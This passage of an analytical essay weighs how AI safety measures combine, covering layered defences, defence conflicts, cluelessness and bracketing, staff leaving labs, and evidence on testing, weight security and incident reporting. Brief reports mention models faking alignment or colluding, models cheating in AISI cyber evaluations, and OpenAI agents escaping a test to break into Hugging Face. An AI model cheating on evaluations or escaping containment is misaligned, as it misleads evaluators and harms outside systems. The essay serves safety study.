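Suppose that one safeguard would prevent 3 units of harm by itself and another would prevent 4. Together they could

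- add, and prevent 7 units, if they deal with separate harms, such as stolen weights and bad medical advice;
- overlap, and prevent between 4 and 7 units, if either of them would have stopped some of the same harm;
- undo each other, and prevent less than 4 units, if installing one makes the other work worse.

Safeguards can also have a larger benefit together than the sum of their separate benefits. For example, an alarm and a response team may prevent a lot together, even though neither prevents anything alone.

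An overlapping safeguard may waste money, but it doesn't increase harm. So the earlier rule that a larger package prevents at least as much harm as a smaller one it contains still holds when safeguards overlap, though it can fail when they undo each other's effects.

### How often do all the layers fail?

Overlap matters most in "defence in depth", where a harm occurs only if every layer of protection fails. Suppose a model's safety training misses 10% of attacks, a filter on its outputs misses 20%, and a human reviewer misses 30%. If these failures are independent, 0.6% of attacks (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) get past all three layers.

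The true share of attacks that get through could be anything from 0 to 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the safety training misses 100. The filter and the reviewer might miss the same 100, in which case they add no protection. Or they might catch all 100 between them, so that none gets through.

For *n* layers with failure rates *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the rate at which they all fail lies between

max(0, Σ*p* − (*n* − 1)) and min *p*.

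The upper limit holds because the layers can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one layer works is at most the sum of their separate chances of working, *n* − Σ*p*, so the chance that they all fail is at least 1 − (*n* − Σ*p*). In the example this is 1 − (3 − 0.6) = −1.4, so the lower limit is zero. It rises above zero only if the average failure rate is above 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for three layers.

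These limits are called Fréchet bounds. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, tells evaluators to use them unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

Which layer to improve depends on whether we assume independence or rely only on the bounds. If failures are independent, halving the reviewer's failure rate from 30% to 15% also halves the joint rate, from 0.6% to 0.3%. But the upper limit on the joint rate stays at 10%. Lowering that limit requires a layer, existing or new, that fails less than 10% of the time.

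### Failures that tend to occur together

An attack that gets past one layer is often clever, so it may well get past the others. If we therefore assume that all three layers fail together at least as often as they would if they were independent, the joint failure rate is between 0.6% and 10%. An assumption about direction has again produced a numerical bound, but it rules out only the best cases and leaves the worst case at 10%. The assumption could be wrong if, for example, a developer built the filter specifically to catch what the safety training misses.

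Testing the layers in pairs is not enough to confirm that they fail independently. Even if every pair fails together exactly as often as independence implies, all three layers could fail together on anything from 0 to 2% of attacks. The tests would still be useful, because that result would lower the upper limit from 10% to 2%.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply this idea to chains of AI agents. They measure how often agents succeed or fail together and calculate the range of reliability consistent with those measurements. In a chain of four stages, going from ten measurements to fourteen narrowed the range by 85.7% and raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. They warn against filling gaps in the measurements with a standard statistical model of how failures are related, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the estimate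 around the wrong value.

They also ran an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed over to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, the second agent fails on about 95% of the tasks the first fails, so a copy of the same model would be a poor check. Some of this overlap may come from the handover itself, but using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced it. Choosing a different company's model made no significant further difference.

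*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar evidence from programming. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A newer study gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

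*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that failures that tend to happen together weaken backup layers but help a process that fails if any single step does. If three steps that all have to work had failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the process would fail 49.6% of the time with independent failures, but only 30% of the time if the failures coincided as much as possible.

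### Do alignment techniques share failures?

Researchers can't yet measure how often alignment techniques would fail together in AI systems far more capable than today's. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead compare seven techniques in theory:

- human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers;
- AI feedback, in which another model makes the judgements using written rules;
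- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains them on the combined result;
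- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then consider seven "failure modes", or conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
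| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
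| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai based these judgements on published research and their own reasoning, not on new experiments. For example, they expect human feedback to fail with very capable AI because people can't reward true answers if they can't tell which answers are true. They call the analysis highly exploratory, and some entries in their table are shaky. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

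Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current training, but they share five of the seven conditions. Using all three may therefore give much less protection than you would expect from three techniques. The difference depends on how likely the conditions are, which the table doesn't show. If all five were very unlikely, the three techniques would rarely fail together.

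Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions from the others, even if those techniques are less reliable. For example, if the main technique fails 10% of the time, a backup that also fails 10% of the time, but always on the same occasions, leaves the joint failure rate at 10%. A backup that fails half the time, but independently of the main technique, cuts it to 5%.

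They also want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have nearly opposite weaknesses. The pair would still be exposed to dangerous generalisation, according to their table, and nobody knows whether debate works in practice. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for it. If techniques turn out to share most of their failures, they think developers should proceed more cautiously with potentially catastrophic systems.

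### When correcting one fault makes things worse

A safeguard can also do harm because of faults elsewhere that it doesn't correct. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. If an ideal arrangement requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, the best arrangement still possible may not meet the others either. Wiens (2015) explains in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that, as a result, nobody can tell in advance whether meeting one more condition will be an improvement.

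*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives an example with three equally important goods, here called bread, cheese and milk. Taxes distort what people buy, so in this model the ideal is to tax none of them. But suppose bread has a 10% tax that has to stay, cheese has an 8% tax and milk has none. Removing the cheese tax would make people worse off. It would correct the balance between cheese and milk, but upset the balance between cheese and bread, which the similar taxes had kept nearly right.

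In this example, the best tax on cheese is 4.6%, and abolishing a cheese tax of less than 9.6% does harm. Someone who knew only that an 8% tax was too high could therefore do harm by abolishing it, though a small enough reduction would help. Lipsey accepts that knowing the direction of the best setting is enough to justify a small step towards it, at least if harm grows faster the further a setting is from the best one.

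Lipsey disagrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about what to do when even the direction is unknown. Ng recommended following the ideal rule, in this case no tax. Lipsey replies that Ng's assumptions favour leaving things as they are, because a step the wrong way would lose more than an equal step the right way would gain. He also doubts that Ng's assumptions hold in general, and without them there is no general case for either policy.

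Similar problems could arise with the disclosure of flaws in AI systems. Suppose companies keep flaws secret and repair them slowly. The table gives invented figures for the harm per year.

| | Slow repairs | Fast repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws kept secret | 10 | 8 |
| Flaws disclosed | 14 | 3 |

Disclosure prevents 5 units of harm when repairs are fast but adds 4 when they are slow, because it then helps attackers more than defenders. A funder who had seen disclosure work well in an industry with fast repairs would therefore wrongly expect it to reduce harm where repairs are slow. Speeding up repairs prevents only 2 units by itself, but both reforms together prevent 7. If the funder can't pay for both at once, it should start with repairs.

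The theorem doesn't imply that correcting one fault usually does harm. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the theorem applies to optimisation in general, not just economics, but only under specific conditions. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains that the warning against correcting one fault alone no longer applies if both the value of the features and the limits on combining them are separable, meaning roughly that each feature can be considered without reference to the rest. So if the benefits of safeguards add up, improving them one at a time is safe.

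### Applying one defence after another

Developers often add defences to a model that already has others. Waheed and colleagues note that combined defences can conflict. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) proposed ways to measure how well successive changes to a model combine and how much their order matters. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested this on six small open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

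They used six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. The safety defences were direct preference optimisation, described earlier, and continuous adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while researchers distort its internal representation of the input. Both privacy defences were forms of unlearning, and both fairness defences reduced stereotyping. Each defence can follow any of the four that have a different target, which makes 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

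For each pair, Meng and colleagues calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

(risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first).

In the smaller Llama model, for example, preference optimisation cut the success rate of harmful prompts from about 65% to 46.7%. An unlearning method called NPO then raised it to 51.0%, which reversed 23% of the improvement.

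In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first defence. The first defence's target risk fell further in 81 pairs and didn't change in the other 6. In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence reversed less than a tenth of the first one's benefit. Conflicts occurred in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a fairness defence, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defence, and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defence.

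The researchers trained each pair only once, so these counts don't show how often such conflicts would occur. But when continuous adversarial training came second, it weakened the fairness defence in all 12 pairs, reversing between 19% and 72% of the benefit, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Most other results varied. Applying NPO after preference optimisation reversed 70% of the safety benefit in the smaller Gemma model, but made the larger one even safer. The order of the safeguards also mattered. In the smaller Llama model, applying an unlearning method called RMU after preference optimisation reversed 31% of the benefit of preference optimisation. In the opposite order, preference optimisation slightly strengthened the privacy protection from RMU.

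To find out why, Meng and colleagues examined activity inside the models in 11 selected cases. They identified patterns linked to each risk, such as the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests. In all eight cases where the first defence weakened, the second had shifted these patterns in the opposite direction to the first. In the other three, both defences had shifted them in the same direction.

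Their proposed repair, conflict-triggered directional retention, adds a penalty during the second round of training whenever the training pushes back in this way. In the six conflicts they tested, the second defence had reversed between 4.5% and 70% of the first one's benefit without the repair. With it, the first defence's benefit stayed intact or grew, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its own. The results are promising, but the researchers chose all six conflicts from cases they had already analysed. The method also requires a record of the model's internal activity before and after the first defence, which a company adapting someone else's model may not have.

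### What to test as a package

A developer can test safeguards separately and add up their effects if the safeguards deal with separate harms and don't change the same model or depend on the same staff. Other combinations need joint tests. A joint test of two safeguards compares four versions of the system: one with neither safeguard, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the safeguards interact.

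Testing every combination of safeguards takes twice as many versions with each safeguard added, so ten safeguards would require 1,024. Testing the full package and then removing each safeguard in turn takes only 11. This shows what each safeguard adds to the rest of the package, but it can miss overlaps. If two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one makes no difference, and a developer might wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

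For layers that guard against the same harm, the developer should run every test attack against every layer, including attacks an earlier layer has blocked. Otherwise, the developer can't tell which layers fail together. Confirming a low joint failure rate also takes many tests. According to *R-BED*, if a package stops all 299 attacks in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. By the same formula, confirming a rate below the 0.6% expected if the layers fail independently would take 498 attacks without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test attacks are independent and typical of real use, but real attackers will repeat whatever gets through.

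A developer that retrains a model to add a defence should retest all the earlier defences on the new version. Results from another model, or from the same defences added in a different order, are a poor substitute. If a safeguard works only when people respond to it, as disclosure does, the test has to include their response.

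## What should be done when the direction itself is in doubt?

The funder has assumed so far that none of its measures does harm. Some people with long experience of AI safety doubt that anyone can be so sure. Holden Karnofsky, for example, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he tends to think the odds of having a good effect overall are worse than 51 to 49. He thought 60 to 40 was more reasonable for people with narrower aims. He still called AI safety a great cause to work in.

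### How safety work could do harm

People in the field have published lists of ways in which their own work might backfire.

| Work | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|
| Research on steering and understanding models | It makes models more useful, which speeds up AI development |
| Safety tests and assurances | Companies and the public feel safer than they are |
| Regulation | Central control helps authoritarians, loose control helps people who misuse AI, and rivalry over the rules raises the risk of war |
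| Public campaigns | They turn part of the public against the cause |
| Strict control of AI systems | AI systems come to treat people as opponents, or people mistreat systems that can suffer |
| Keeping humans in power | The humans who end up in charge are worse than the AI would have been |
| Recruiting and professionalising | The field grows but becomes less honest and less careful |

Concern about safety also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable models.

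Nobody has assigned probabilities to these routes, and someone could write an equally long list of unexpected benefits. Most of the routes are failures of implementation robustness, because the work has side effects or moves its target the wrong way. The doubt about which humans end up in charge concerns outcome robustness instead, and better execution would not remove it.

### Why being probably right is not enough

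Suppose a measure helps with probability *p* and otherwise does harm. If *G* is the average gain when it helps and *L* the average loss when it harms, the expected effect is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Someone who is 60% confident in a measure, but thinks that the possible harm is twice the possible gain, should expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The measure is probably good and still a bad bet. It breaks even when

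*p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*).

| Harm compared with gain | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

If a measure has a 51% chance of helping and otherwise does harm, its expected effect is positive only if the harm (*L*) is less than 1.04 times the gain (*G*). At odds like Karnofsky's, then, whether the expected effect is positive depends almost entirely on the relative sizes of the harm and the gain. If the measure might also do nothing, the funder should check whether the probability of help divided by the probability of harm is greater than *L*/*G*.

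A pilot can make a measure worth trying even when its expected effect at full scale is negative. Suppose the funder first applies the measure at a tenth of full scale, learns whether it helps or harms, and expands it to full scale only if it helps. The expected effect is then 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.52, compared with −0.2 for going straight to full scale. As with the trials described earlier, this works only if the results arrive in time, and a company's growing complacency may not show up during a pilot.

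A funder with no credible value for *p* can still use minimax regret if it can put upper bounds on both the gain and the harm. If the gain is at most 1 and the harm at most 2, the earlier formula for dividing a budget puts a third of the money into the measure, which keeps regret to at most 2/3.

### The argument from unawareness

All of this needs some estimate of how large the gains and harms could be. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we have no adequate estimate of an action's total effect on everyone, however distant in space and time. A later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), sets out the argument as three premises.

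1. To prefer one action to another because of its overall consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that it has the higher expected value. Roughly, she must expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. A rule of thumb in its favour isn't enough by itself.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no grounds to expect that either action has the higher value, or that the two are equal. They are then incomparable.
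3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse, because many possible consequences have never occurred to us in any detail, or at all.

It follows that concern for overall consequences never justifies preferring any action to any other. Other reasons survive, such as honesty and compassion.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. DiGiovanni points out that someone who had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human aims might try to speed up AI to prevent other disasters. We may be missing something just as important. The possibilities we have thought of are also a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends talk about. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much, since the number of categories multiplies with every feature we add, and each category still contains both good and bad scenarios.

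He tries this on AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. He guesses that working on it changes the chance of a permanent AI takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance that benevolent humans shape the future by −0.5 to +1 percentage points. He admits that he made up the numbers, and says that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. If a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth 100 units, the second range alone puts the value of the work between −0.5 and +1 units.

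### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described this problem in 2016 and called it complex cluelessness. We have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects are systematically better than another's, and other reasons to think that they are worse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. This differs from the uncertainty about any small act, such as holding a door open. That act could change who is born and so lead to a tyrant or a great doctor, but we have no reason to expect one more than the other, so the possibilities cancel.

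In 2021 Andreas Mogensen applied this to charity. Donating malaria nets saves children's lives, which looks far better than granting wishes to critically ill children. But saving lives might also increase the population, which could have large good or bad effects on later generations. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) assigned numbers to this case in *Bracketing Cluelessness*.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, otherwise |
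|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Granting a wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor grants the wish, and between a 20% and an 80% chance if she buys nets. (Kollin and colleagues start the second range at 30%, but then buying nets could never be better for future people, so the comparison for them would not be in doubt.) Granting the wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 units. Buying nets is worth between −60 and 30. Under maximality, the donor may do either.

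This differs from a tie, in which one extra unit of benefit from the nets would settle the choice. Here, the extra unit moves the nets' range to between −59 and 31, which still includes 6, so the choice remains unsettled.

### Acting on a best guess

The obvious reply is that people should act on their best estimate. In August 2026, the EA Forum published replies to DiGiovanni during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The forum's related competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

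Defenders of best guesses have a good argument, which DiGiovanni attributes to Richard Ngo: people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that any sensible way of filling in the gaps leads to the same choice of lunch, whereas conclusions about the far future change with arbitrary details. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the dispute one of degree, and a decision about next year's AI incidents could fall on either side.

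Another defence is that a guess only has to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters have done better than chance on political questions a few years ahead, and their skill might carry over weakly to longer periods. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that it does, and that intuitions about the far future might reflect our biases.

Some people would assume that unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that when we discover a new consideration, we should also revise our view of those still undiscovered, so we can no longer assume they cancel. In the comments on Tremlett's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), a reader answered that we should update when we learn something new, but until then can treat real unknowns as zero. This seems right for unknowns we have no inkling of. It is less convincing for the listed backfire routes, where we have some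 evidence on both sides and can't weigh it.

DiGiovanni's most basic objection is that choosing one precise number over many others is arbitrary. He also denies that having to choose gives us a reason for any particular choice. Still, if no option is better than another, acting on a best guess can't be worse than the alternatives on those grounds. His argument matters in practice mainly when the guess conflicts with something else a person values, such as keeping a promise or helping people nearby.

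### Questioning the standard

Other critics reject the first premise. They note that simple rules of thumb often do well when detailed models fail, so perhaps a good rule is justification enough. DiGiovanni replies that we would need some reason to believe that the rule leads to better consequences in this setting. Some philosophers start from the belief that some actions do more good than others. They are more certain of this than of any premise that implies otherwise, so they conclude that one of the premises is false. DiGiovanni answers that we can't perceive total consequences directly, so we can't be more confident in a ranking of actions than in the judgments about consequences it adds up.

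In the essay that won the competition, Elliott Thornley argues that ranges of probabilities can still justify some preferences. If an option would never be the best choice, the theorem that ruled out Wellman's odd medical plan gives people grounds to prefer some random mixture of options to it. Thornley suggests discarding such options and choosing one that is the single best under at least some of the probabilities.

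Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called this "a really neat argument" but doubted that it offers much guidance. An option that survives may be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. He also doubted that people can identify which options survive in practice.

Magnus Vinding objected to maximality because a single probability distribution that ranks the options differently can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggested a graded measure, which divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the donations, the midpoints are 6 and −15 and the half-widths are 0 and 45, so the measure favours granting the wish by 21/45, or 0.47. A value of 1 or more means the ranges don't overlap. Clifton worries that nobody knows where such ranges end. If the worst case for the nets were −20 instead of −60, the midpoint would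 be 5 and the measure would fall to 0.04.

Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so this isn't an independent verdict.

### Keeping options open

If people can't tell which direction is better, they could save money, do research and avoid steps that are hard to undo. Vinding recommends research and flexible resources. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* gives a further reason for this, which is that a question can be hard and still allow progress. Saying that we are clueless is a much bolder claim than saying that a question is hard, because it implies that nobody could form a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated.

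DiGiovanni accepts that later decision makers may know more, but points out that waiting has effects too. Money saved for later can't pay for something urgent now, and other people may copy the delay. Research can also draw attention to a plan that turns out worse than what people would otherwise have done.

Keeping options open, like running a pilot, helps only if we get answers in time to act on them, and we will get none about the next million years. A funder that wants fewer AI incidents over the next five years therefore has a much easier problem than DiGiovanni's altruist, but it has to admit that it is leaving out all other effects.

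### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues offer a principled method called *bracketing*, in which a decision maker sets aside the effects whose direction she can't judge and decides based on the rest. They divide effects by who receives them and propose two versions of the method.

- *Bottom-up bracketing* asks, for each person separately, which option is better. It drops everyone for whom the answer is unclear, then adds up the effects on those who remain.
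- *Top-down bracketing* looks for the largest groups of people for whom the total effect has a clear direction. One option wins if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

In the donation case, the comparison is clear for each of the two children and unclear for future people. Both versions of bracketing set future people aside, compare 10 with 1 and choose the nets. This matches common sense, but it ignores that the possible harm to future people is much larger than the possible benefit. Compared with granting a wish, the nets might leave them up to 15 units better off or up to 75 worse off. If the donor could split her money and the effects scaled in proportion, only 24/(24 + 66), or 27%, would go to the nets under minimax regret. A supporter of bracketing could reply that the ends of the range are too arbitrary to influence the decision that much.

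The two versions can conflict. In another example from Kollin and colleagues, three people are affected and two possible states have unknown probabilities.

| | State 1: persons 1, 2, 3 | Total | State 2: persons 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option Y | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is always better off with X. Person 2 is better off with X only if state 1 has a probability above two thirds, and person 3 only if that probability is below one third, so the direction of the effect is unclear for both. Under bottom-up bracketing, we leave persons 2 and 3 out and choose X. Under top-down bracketing, we choose Y, because the total for all three people clearly favors Y, 20 to 11.

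Bottom-up bracketing therefore chooses X, even though X is 9 units worse in total in every state, which violates dominance. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends the choice of X. It argues that person 1 can object to Y, while neither of the other two has grounds to object to X given what anyone knows, and that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. This has some appeal as a view about fairness, but a funder that aims to reduce total harm can hardly accept it, since the funder would know in advance that choosing X gives up 9 units.

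### Circular preferences

Both versions can also go round in circles. Here there are two people, and again nobody knows the probabilities.

| | State 1: persons 1, 2 | State 2: persons 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option Y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option Z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Between X and Y, the effect on person 2 is unclear, so only the effect on person 1 counts, and X wins. Between Y and Z, the same thing happens and Y wins. But in both states, moving from X to Z benefits person 2 by more than person 1 loses, so Z beats X. The circle arises because the comparisons don't all bracket out the same people.

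Someone with circular preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves her with a worse version of what she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her evaluate whole plans. She first discards any plan that she should not start, or should later abandon, based on an ordinary comparison of total consequences. She then applies bracketing only to the plans that remain. They are not confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing, because it may fail to recommend gathering information that would resolve the doubt. For a single choice among X, Y and Z, the rule they suggest permits all three.

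It is also unclear which effects to bracket. DiGiovanni notes that a donor could call the lives saved by nets clear and set aside everything else, but she could equally do this with one route by which the donation makes a vast happy future less likely. Impartial Partially answers that effects divide naturally by person. But nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can judge the balance. In his comments on Tremlett's announcement, he says that the forms of bracketing he knows of either leave people out for weak reasons or give no guidance.

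### Should safety-minded staff leave frontier AI companies?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who led work on the *International AI Safety Report*, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Many safety-minded staff joined these companies to reduce the danger from AI, so the dispute is about whether their work actually reduces it.

The general arguments on each side depend on several causal links, and the two sides sign some of these links differently.

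| What staying affects | Case for leaving | Case for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the company's own models | Improves it a little, when managers listen | Improves it |
| Speed of AI development | Increases it, because safer models are easier to sell | Hardly changes it, because the company would hire someone else |
| Outside pressure for stricter rules | Weakens it, because the presence of safety staff reassures people | Strengthens it, because insiders know what to warn about |
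| Danger from the company's being ahead | Increases it, because rivals race harder | Reduces it, because a less careful company would otherwise lead |

Both sides can agree that safety staff make their own company's models safer, and argue only about how much. They disagree most sharply about the last link, which is whether having a careful company at the front makes the world safer. Helping that company stay ahead does good if it does, but harm if the company's lead mainly provokes rivals. The race models described earlier produced both results, depending on how hostile the rivals were and how much they stood to gain.

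OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra, as described earlier. The pause is relevant to the first link because it shows that concern about safety can slow a frontier company down. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have paused with fewer safety staff, or how the pause affected its competitors.

Whether safety staff should leave may also depend on how many would leave together. A company can replace a single researcher, perhaps with someone less cautious. If most of its safety staff left at once, it might struggle to replace them and might face questions from customers and regulators. Bengio addressed safety-minded staff in general, but each of them has to decide without knowing what the others will do. It also matters what a person does after leaving. Clifton compared staying at a relatively responsible AI company with leaving to push for a pause, and gave staying as an example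 of an option that is best under some probabilities and terrible under others.

Bracketing individual links would not settle whether staff should stay, because the answer depends on which links are bracketed. Someone who sets aside the two links with opposite signs and keeps the safer models will conclude that they should stay, while someone who is sure only that safety work speeds up development will conclude that they should leave. Staying is easier to reverse, because staff can usually resign later, whereas a company may not take back someone who has left. But years of salary, shares and friendships at a company can change what its staff are willing to believe about it.

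## What does this imply for current AI safety measures, and what should be measured first?

The funder's three measures have real counterparts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to each of them, and to two other measures that people often propose: removing hazardous material from training data and slowing the training of the most capable models.

### External testing before release

External testing is meant to prevent harm from flaws that a developer would otherwise miss. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, states that the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. Developers also act on what testers find. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI worked with the institute between May and August 2025 to test and improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

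Nobody has measured how much harm outside testing prevents. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. But developers may have improved their safeguards for many reasons, and we don't know how the newer model would have done without outside testers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testers reach a model only through an interface. They can't see how the company uses the model internally. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. A tester with this kind of access can find everything an interface would reveal and more, so deeper access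 is better if it costs no more.

Charnock and colleagues list the added burdens: the staff time that assessments take, the risk that trade secrets leak, and the legal trouble that an embarrassing finding could cause.

The main way safety measures can backfire is by giving false reassurance. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may not reflect what a model can do. Tests can also cause damage directly. That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack. Outside testers who run similar tests take a similar risk.

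### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Better security should therefore reduce harm from stolen models, but I know of no study that measures by how much, and the harm would depend on who stole them.

There is a rough bound in time, though. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models anyone can download with the best models companies keep private. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as a private model released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

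So a criminal who fails to steal today's best private model may be able to download one with similar hacking skills in four to seven months. If the stolen model would have caused *h* units of harm a month, protecting it prevents roughly 4*h* to 7*h* units of harm from this kind of criminal. Nobody knows *h*, but the funder can still infer from this bound that much of the benefit is temporary.

The bound covers only cyber skills, and only thieves who would be satisfied with an open model. A state that wants the weights to speed up its own research might gain far more. The lag could also grow, because two private models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open models may not repeat them soon. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model was still significantly behind the latest private ones.

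Tight security can backfire by keeping out people who would have found dangerous flaws, so protecting weights conflicts to some extent with external testing. Charnock and colleagues think that having testers work in the company's offices reduces this conflict, since the company can control physical access there better than it can control a remote connection.

### Shared incident reporting

Incident reporting is meant to stop one company's accident from happening again at another. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and contain little about how companies and governments should respond together when prevention fails. The case for reporting rests largely on examples from other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to raise an alarm within a set time, and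 the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents.

The Hugging Face attack shows both the promise and the difficulty of investigating AI incidents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published what they learned. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. One of its requests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, is to let investigators search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

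Mengesha warns that false alarms make people take later alarms less seriously and create pressure to relax standards. Disclosure can also help attackers when repairs are slow, as in the earlier example. The burden of reporting and maintaining the monitoring falls on the companies that do it, while everyone shares the benefits, so companies will tend to do too little of both.

Nobody has measured a size here either, but simple logic gives an upper limit. If reporting works only by preventing repeats, it can't prevent more harm than repeats cause. Should 30% of the harm come from incidents that resemble an earlier one, then reporting prevents at most 30%. (It might do better if companies also drew more general lessons.)

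### Removing hazardous material from training data

For data filtering, researchers have, unusually, measured the size of the effects, although for proxies. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list, and in some versions a second program then selected which flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

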